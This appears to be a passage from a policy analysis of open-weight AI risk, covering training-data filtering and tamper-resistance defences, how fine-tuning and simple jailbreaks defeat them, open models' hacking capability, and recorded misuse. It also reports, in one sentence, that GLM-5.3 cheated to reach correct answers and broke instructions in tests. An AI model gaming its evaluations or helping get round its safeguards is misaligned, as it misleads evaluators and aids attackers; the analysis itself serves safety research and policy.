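O'Brien's team, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens of text. They tested the models on a multiple-choice exam of fairly harmless questions about related knowledge, such as how viruses mutate. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a harder version in which the model never saw the choices together.

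They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text:

| Test | Filtered models | Models with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Exam without further training | At chance level on the harder version, weaker on multiple choice | Slightly better on multiple choice, slightly worse on the harder version |
| Fine-tuning on the dangerous subject | Resisted 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
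| Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text | No change | Quickly lost their protection |
| Questions with the answer supplied in the prompt | Answered well | Mostly failed to answer |
| Fine-tuning and supplied answers together | Failed to resist | Failed to resist |

The Wikipedia result is the best evidence for the theory. A model can learn little about biological weapons from ordinary encyclopedia articles, so if training on them restores the knowledge, that knowledge was probably in the model all along.

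Filtering did not noticeably harm general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. But the general-knowledge test left out biology, and a separate biology test left out virology and medical genetics because those two subjects overlapped too much with the removed material. The filtered models are probably worse at those two subjects, but these tests could not show by how much.

Ten thousand steps is also less protection than it sounds, because the hostile fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 an hour for each. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the exam and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost would stop many individuals, but a well-funded group could pay for the data and then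 share it or the retrained model.

Filtering's failure when a model is given the answers matters because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. They argue that the model adds little, since a person who can find a paper can also read it. This is only partly reassuring, because they chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. The test therefore does not show whether a filtered model could help a novice understand a difficult paper, where a novice would need the most help.

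The team also trained models on false information about the subject, on the theory that this would be even harder to correct than a gap in knowledge. It worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still made the models more familiar with biology.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers who want to keep the training data intact can try tamper-resistant training instead. They simulate attempts to restore harmful behaviour and adjust the weights so that those attempts work less well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and described it as the first to withstand the paper's own demanding tests.

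Other researchers soon found that TAR was weaker than this suggested. O'Brien and colleagues cite evaluations by Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025, which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated skills. The original claim covered only the attacks that TAR's inventors had tried. Designers find it hard to think of every way around their own defence, so tests by other people deserve more weight.

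Newer defences have a similar problem. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested protected models with well-known methods that need no fine-tuning. Across three sets of harmful requests, these methods raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Kuo and colleagues explain that the defences assume an attacker must teach the model new harmful behaviour, but ordinary training has already given it a good deal of harmful knowledge.

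That explanation favors filtering, which removes some of the knowledge itself. O'Brien's team found that filtered models with circuit breaking added resisted several kinds of attack better than models with either defense alone, although combining fine-tuning with supplied answers still defeated both defenses together.

### Which capabilities depend on particular documents

Anthropic also tested filtering in 2025, on a wider range of subjects that included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic and *Deep Ignorance* used different filters, but both lowered scores on tests of harmful capability and left unrelated abilities intact, so Thinking Machines describes the results as early promise. Neither study shows how hard it would be to restore the missing knowledge in a model as capable as today's best.

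OpenAI's gpt-oss is a less encouraging case. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective when it attacked its own model. They suggest that success may depend on the details of the filtering. These are hard to compare because developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. The failure of a filter that missed many relevant documents would be weak evidence that a thorough one would fail.

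Thinking Machines suggests that biology might suit filtering because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work. A model learns these from particular documents and may not be able to work them out by reasoning. The company calls this a hypothesis and accepts that a capable enough model might re-derive what a developer removed.

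Filtering has worked less well against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests. Some models trained without toxic material were easier to manipulate than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be abusive without precise knowledge, and that it may need to see bad behaviour in training to learn to avoid it. Casper and colleagues write that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics within them. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

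### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has since tried to reduce hacking ability in a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the model on 23 October 2026, and the weights appeared on 4 November. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computing used for later training, including practice on tasks from hundreds of fields.

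*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account that the model steadily became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in a late phase of ordinary training and to security tasks among the practice problems. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming material.

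Moonshot then measured the difference on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux operating system. A model passed a task if it produced a working attack within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores for two other models as well:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
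| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score by 57.2 points without the removal and by 47.7 points with it, about five-sixths as much. This is most likely because exploiting a flaw uses the same abilities as ordinary programming, such as understanding unfamiliar code and testing changes until something works. A developer cannot remove those abilities without ruining the product.

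The comparison does not prove this, because Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training. K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had already learned about security, and later practice in general programming may have made it better at using that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, tested a model that had not seen the filtered documents at any stage. The scores in the comparison were also close to the maximum, which makes the difference look small, but the filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

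How much the removal achieved depends partly on one's view of release. It kept K3.1 Pro from beating DeepSeek's open model on this test, which fits the company's stated aim of not letting open weights extend the frontier of hacking ability. Someone who counts only marginal risk could reasonably be satisfied with that, but someone who judges weights by their worst modified form would point out that 81% is already high and that a skilled team could try to restore the missing training.

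Outsiders have not yet settled either point. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a test by FAR.AI, published five days after the weights appeared. The model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, but a simple bypass raised this to as much as 99.4%. The test measured refusals, so it does not show how well the model can hack.

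No outside measurement of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability seems to have been published since its weights were released. ExploitBench is the obvious test to use. American and British government testers gave the model's predecessor a score of 32% on it in July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and GLM-5.3 later scored 54.4%. A score for K3.1 Pro would show whether Moonshot's in-house figures exaggerate either the improvement or the reduction.

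### What defenders and researchers lose

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good uses for it, such as vaccine laboratories and security teams. According to Maier, Moonshot argues that open access to K3.1 Pro helps defenders, including teams that check old code rarely reviewed for security.

O'Brien's team chose to remove too much rather than too little, so their filter also removed harmless documents. A better filter would reduce that loss but could not eliminate it, because some documents are useful for both medicine and weapons.

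When the missing capability consists of facts, honest users can supply them fairly easily. A laboratory can give the model its own papers to read, making use of the weakness O'Brien's team found, that a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The team suggests that the provider of a hosted model could also filter the model and connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. One model could then serve trusted users and everyone else without relying on refusals to protect that knowledge.

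A security team given a weaker hacking model has no equivalent document to add. It could fine-tune the model on security tasks, but an attacker could do the same. Moonshot has already trained a stronger version, which it could instead offer to vetted defenders through an API.

Safety researchers also need models with the capability intact, because they study what filtering does by comparing filtered and unfiltered models. O'Brien's team published both kinds for this purpose but withheld the documents it had removed. That was a sensible compromise for small models with little dangerous ability. Publishing an unfiltered frontier model would defeat the purpose of the filter, so researchers would have to study it under controlled access.

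### A test at frontier scale

Filtering could fail in larger models even if the filter is just as accurate. If a training set contains a million dangerous documents and the filter catches 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 would be about 40% as many as O'Brien's team used in hostile fine-tuning. A small model might learn little from them, but Casper and colleagues warn that larger models may learn more from each example and so need more thorough filtering. Large training sets also contain many languages, and images that a word search cannot check.

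The most direct test would be to train two frontier models from scratch on the same data, but with one model's data filtered at every stage. Few companies would pay for a second model just for this comparison. It would be cheaper to train pairs of models at several smaller sizes, perhaps 7 billion, 70 billion and 700 billion weights, and see whether the protection from filtering weakens as the models grow.

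An outside team would then try to train each filtered model to match its unfiltered twin, using the same budget and the same kinds of data. The main result would be how much training this took. If the 7-billion-parameter model needed 500 million tokens, the next one 50 million and the largest 5 million, filtering would offer little protection at the frontier. If all three needed about 500 million, the protection would not be weakening as models grew, and the remaining question would be who could obtain that much suitable data.

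Besides exam questions, the testers would need practical tasks, such as finding mistakes in harmless laboratory procedures that require similar skills. They should give the models search tools and difficult papers to see how much a filtered model could still help a novice. They should also measure performance in virology, medical genetics and defensive security, where filtering is most likely to hurt honest users. Before testing starts, the developer should state what loss of protection would count as failure.

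Hacking needs its own version of the test, with security material removed from the first stage of training onwards and general programming material left in. If the filtered model still learned to write attacks nearly as well as the unfiltered one, developers would have to treat hacking as part of programming skill, and they could make an open model less hazardous only by also making it worse at programming.

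Moonshot could help with a smaller experiment now, because it has already trained K3.1 Pro both with and without the security material. Government testers could examine the stronger version on Moonshot's servers, then fine-tune the published version on security tasks and record how much data it takes to close the 9.5-point gap. If a few hundred examples were enough, removing the material would barely delay a capable attacker.

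## How long a release stays dangerous, and what harm has been recorded

A developer that cannot keep a dangerous skill out of an open model can still ask how long the skill will matter. Chemists ask the same about toxic substances, because one that breaks down quickly does less damage than one that lasts. REACH counts a substance as persistent if its half-life in fresh water (the time it takes for half of it to break down) is more than 40 days. If a factory steadily releases a kilogram a day into water, the amount there levels off at about 3 kilograms for a substance with a half-life of 2 days, and about 87 kilograms for one with a half-life of 60 days.

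Model weights do not break down, but the danger they add can shrink, and the total harm depends as much on how quickly it shrinks as on how large it is at first. If a release initially causes one extra successful attack a month and this rate halves every six months, it causes about 9 extra attacks in total. If the rate halves only every five years, the total is about 87.

Better defences and stronger models can both lower the rate, but only better defences make people safer. If software makers fix the flaws a model can exploit, attacks that use the model to exploit them fail. If a stronger open model appears, attackers switch to it, and the older model adds less danger only because the new one adds more. A stronger hosted model replaces the old one only for attackers who can get past its provider's controls.

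For some harms, the danger may hardly shrink over time. No software update protects a child whose photograph someone feeds into an image model, and a model from 2022 can still make illegal pictures however good newer models become. Hacking is different because software changes, and researchers have measured how quickly open models catch up at hacking.

### How far open models trail in hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two open models with earlier closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws, attacking websites and working out how a program works without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks needed only a general technical background, and eight needed at least ten years' experience in security.

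AISI also ran a longer test called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A human expert would take roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model started with access to the network and made ten attempts.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
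| 32-step attack | As far as Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of one full-length attempt at the attack | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper. An attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, enough for 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. Low prices help an attacker most on tasks where a model sometimes succeeds, since the attacker can keep trying, and less on tasks where it gets stuck at the same step every time. AISI calculated these costs from the developers'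 advertised prices, so attackers might pay more or less.

The simulated network had no staff defending it, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that finished the attack might fail against a well-run company. AISI also treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks. The figures cover only hacking, and they probably underestimate the open models slightly, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

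The open models had caught up only with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would match them.

Later tests suggest that open models are improving quickly but have not caught up. According to the NIST page on AISI's joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so in about 20 of 41 tasks. The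 testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them.

GLM-5.3's weights came out a month after Kimi K3's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open models on the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Its score matched that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the higher figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

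### When patching can keep up

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers have a similarly capable open model. But fixes take time to write and install. Suppose defenders find a flaw one month after a closed model appears, the software's maker needs two more months to fix it, and half the remaining users install the fix each month. Half the users are still exposed if the open model arrives four months after the closed one, compared with about 6% if it arrives after seven. The damage could therefore differ greatly between the two ends of AISI's range.

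Some users take much longer to install fixes. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but in May the attack still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England. Old hospital scanners and home routers may never get a fix. If they don't, an old AI model will remain dangerous to them for as long as they stay connected.

A head start also works better for old flaws than for new ones, because the fix can show attackers where to look. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes Firefox's code, including security fixes that have not yet reached users. The team gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that could steal a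 file from anyone who visited it.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. For the most recent versions, the published fixes were not enough because Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file. The model also needed an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the team reported it.

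The $1,000 per attack excludes most of the team's spending. Its research on Firefox cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment. The team spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success, but does not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe. Better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

Software makers can respond by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, or by shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week, but a week is still far longer than 12 hours. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began using a critical flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store code, the day after it became public. The case shows how little time defenders can have outside the laboratory, whether or not the attackers used AI.

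Defences against disease take longer to build. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Making and giving the doses took many more months. If open models trailed closed ones in biology by four to seven months, as they do in hacking, even a vaccine programme as exceptionally fast as that one would take longer than the lag.

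Defenders also would not know which pathogen to prepare for. They could use the time for general measures, such as screening DNA orders and improving ventilation, but these depend on laws, factories and buildings, which change slowly. The danger a model adds in biology could therefore last for years, while much of the danger it adds in hacking might fade within months for people who update their software.

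### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai and its critics largely agree that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. According to Axios, the company advertised a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in portraying a free rival as dangerous and Z.ai has an interest in portraying its model as powerful, so both have a motive to say the model hacks well.

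In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, adds that the model broke instructions in separate tests, so evaluators need to check how it earned its scores.

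The disagreement is mostly about safeguards and consequences. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. They concluded that the release had significantly increased malicious people's ability to hack, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

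At the launch in August, as Baptista and Chen reported, Z.ai had pointed to its limited early access and its safeguards.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, but stronger refusals would probably have achieved little once the weights were public. The criticism applies better to the decision to publish and to Z.ai's own hosted service, where the company can still filter requests. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 through several providers, including Z.ai, and none blocked the attacks on Firefox. Epoch AI had described the work as a security exercise, but a real attacker could make the same claim.

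Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build open models, made the main challenge to Anthropic's conclusion. In early October he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if someone had released Claude Mythos Preview's weights in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected existing trouble to accelerate, but he did not expect a disaster.

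A run of serious disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous and that "fine" may have been the wrong word. He now expects an expensive and turbulent adjustment in the software industry. He also points out that the Firefox attack is only one part of a crime, because the attacker still has to get people to visit the page.

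Lambert is right that a working attack in a test is not the same as harm, and his willingness to revisit a prediction after a month is useful. But a month was too short to test it, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims often discover a break-in months later. His claim is also compatible with Anthropic's, since a model can significantly help attackers without causing a disaster. A year without a collapse of public infrastructure would therefore be evidence against the most alarming predictions but not against Anthropic's narrower conclusion.

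Companies on both sides stand to gain from winning the argument. A summary of MIT Technology Review's October article, in *Media Monitor* (2026), describes a public fight between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants more caution, and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, who wanted the United States to develop more open models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art. OpenAI has published weights itself but earns its money mainly from closed models.

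Huang has since left Nvidia. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports the Financial Times' view that his departure could weaken the open models he championed. If so, the amount of money behind each side of the debate may change before there is new evidence to justify it.

### Harm on record

The clearest harm from open weights is sexual imagery of children. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The IWF reported that offenders were running openly available image models on their own computers, where no company could detect them. Its analysts also found 13 AI-generated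 abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

These are observed harms, not test results. Some of the images show real children, including past victims of abuse, and investigators must spend time working out whether a child in a picture is real and in danger. But the totals do not separate open models from hosted ones. In January 2026 the IWF also reported sexual images of girls that forum users said they had made with Grok, a hosted model.

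Criminals also sell language models adapted for fraud and hacking, though their role in actual crimes is harder to establish, since the existence of a product does not show that its buyers succeeded in harming anyone. The best known is WormGPT, which appeared in 2023 and which its seller said he had built on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two newer products sold under the same name and found that one used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, while the other used Grok through its API. A criminal product's name is therefore poor evidence that it uses an open-weight model.

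Documented attacks with a known open model are rarer. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that had been emailed to officials. It used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to generate commands for collecting files from the infected computer. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state group. The software reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, so a company could have seen the requests and blocked them. The commands were simple enough that the attackers could have written them without AI.

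A month later the security firm ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, and it had no victims. Like the Firefox experiment, it is evidence of what attackers could do.

More recent attacks have caused real damage, but it isn't clear which type of release was responsible. Paganini (2026), in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*, reports that an AI agent broke into DIVD, a Dutch group of volunteers who report security flaws. The agent used two previously unknown flaws in the group's help-desk software to take full control within seconds, then stole data and moved on to other services. The attack is evidence about open weights only if investigators can show that the agent ran on an open model.

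### Why the record is wrong in both directions

Misuse of open weights is easy to miss. Providers of hosted models keep records and publish cases of misuse, but they have no record of what someone does with a model run at home. Victims see the stolen files or the convincing email, but not the model that was used. Public case files therefore probably overrepresent API misuse relative to misuse of open weights.

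The lack of a confirmed case would be reassuring only if investigators were good at identifying the model used in an attack. Suppose attackers used GLM-5.3 in 50 successful attacks. If investigators had a 5% chance of identifying the model in each attack, there would be about an 8% chance that they would not identify it in any of the 50. If they had only a 1% chance in each attack, that figure would rise to about 60%.

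People can also blame open weights for too much harm. They may assume that a fast or polished attack involved AI, or that a criminal's AI was an open model. Counts of abuse images can rise because analysts search harder or because copies of one image appear on many sites.

The number of disclosed software flaws is an especially misleading measure of harm. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that in October an OpenAI model found a major flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites. The discovery added to that month's alarm but gave PHP's developers a chance to fix the flaw. A rise in disclosures may mean that defenders are getting better at finding flaws, even though each disclosure briefly helps attackers.

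### The incident data that would settle it

Investigators could correct much of this bias by choosing cases at random instead of waiting for providers to announce them. Suppose a public body picked 500 serious computer crimes a year this way and paid for a thorough investigation of each, including an examination of any seized machines. If 50 involved open weights, the true share among all such crimes would probably be between 7% and 13%. Cases in which nobody could identify the model would need their own category, since counting them as free of AI would recreate the bias.

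Each record should give the model and version, whether anyone had altered it, and whether it ran on a private machine, a rented server or a provider's API. Investigators should also judge what the attacker could have done with an older model or an ordinary hacking tool. Otherwise, the data would show how often criminals use open models but not how much harm the models add.

Repeating the survey would show how long attackers keep using a model. If GLM-5.3 turned up in 40 cases in its first six months, 20 in the next six and 10 in the six after that, its use in crime would have a half-life of about six months. But if the total for all open models stayed at 40 every six months, attackers would have switched to newer ones.

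For attacks on software, the record also needs to include the dates when the flaw became public, the fix became available, the victim installed it and the attack took place. If most victims had ignored a fix for months, holding back the weights a little longer would have helped them less than automatic updates. If most attacks came within hours of a fix becoming public, software makers would need to ship fixes faster. If most attacks used flaws that defenders were still repairing when the weights came out, releasing the weights later could have prevented some of them.

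Abuse imagery needs a separate count, because it has no patch dates. The IWF and police could record the name and age of each image model they find on offenders' computers. If models from 2022 still accounted for many new images in 2027, that would be good evidence that this danger lasts for years after a release.
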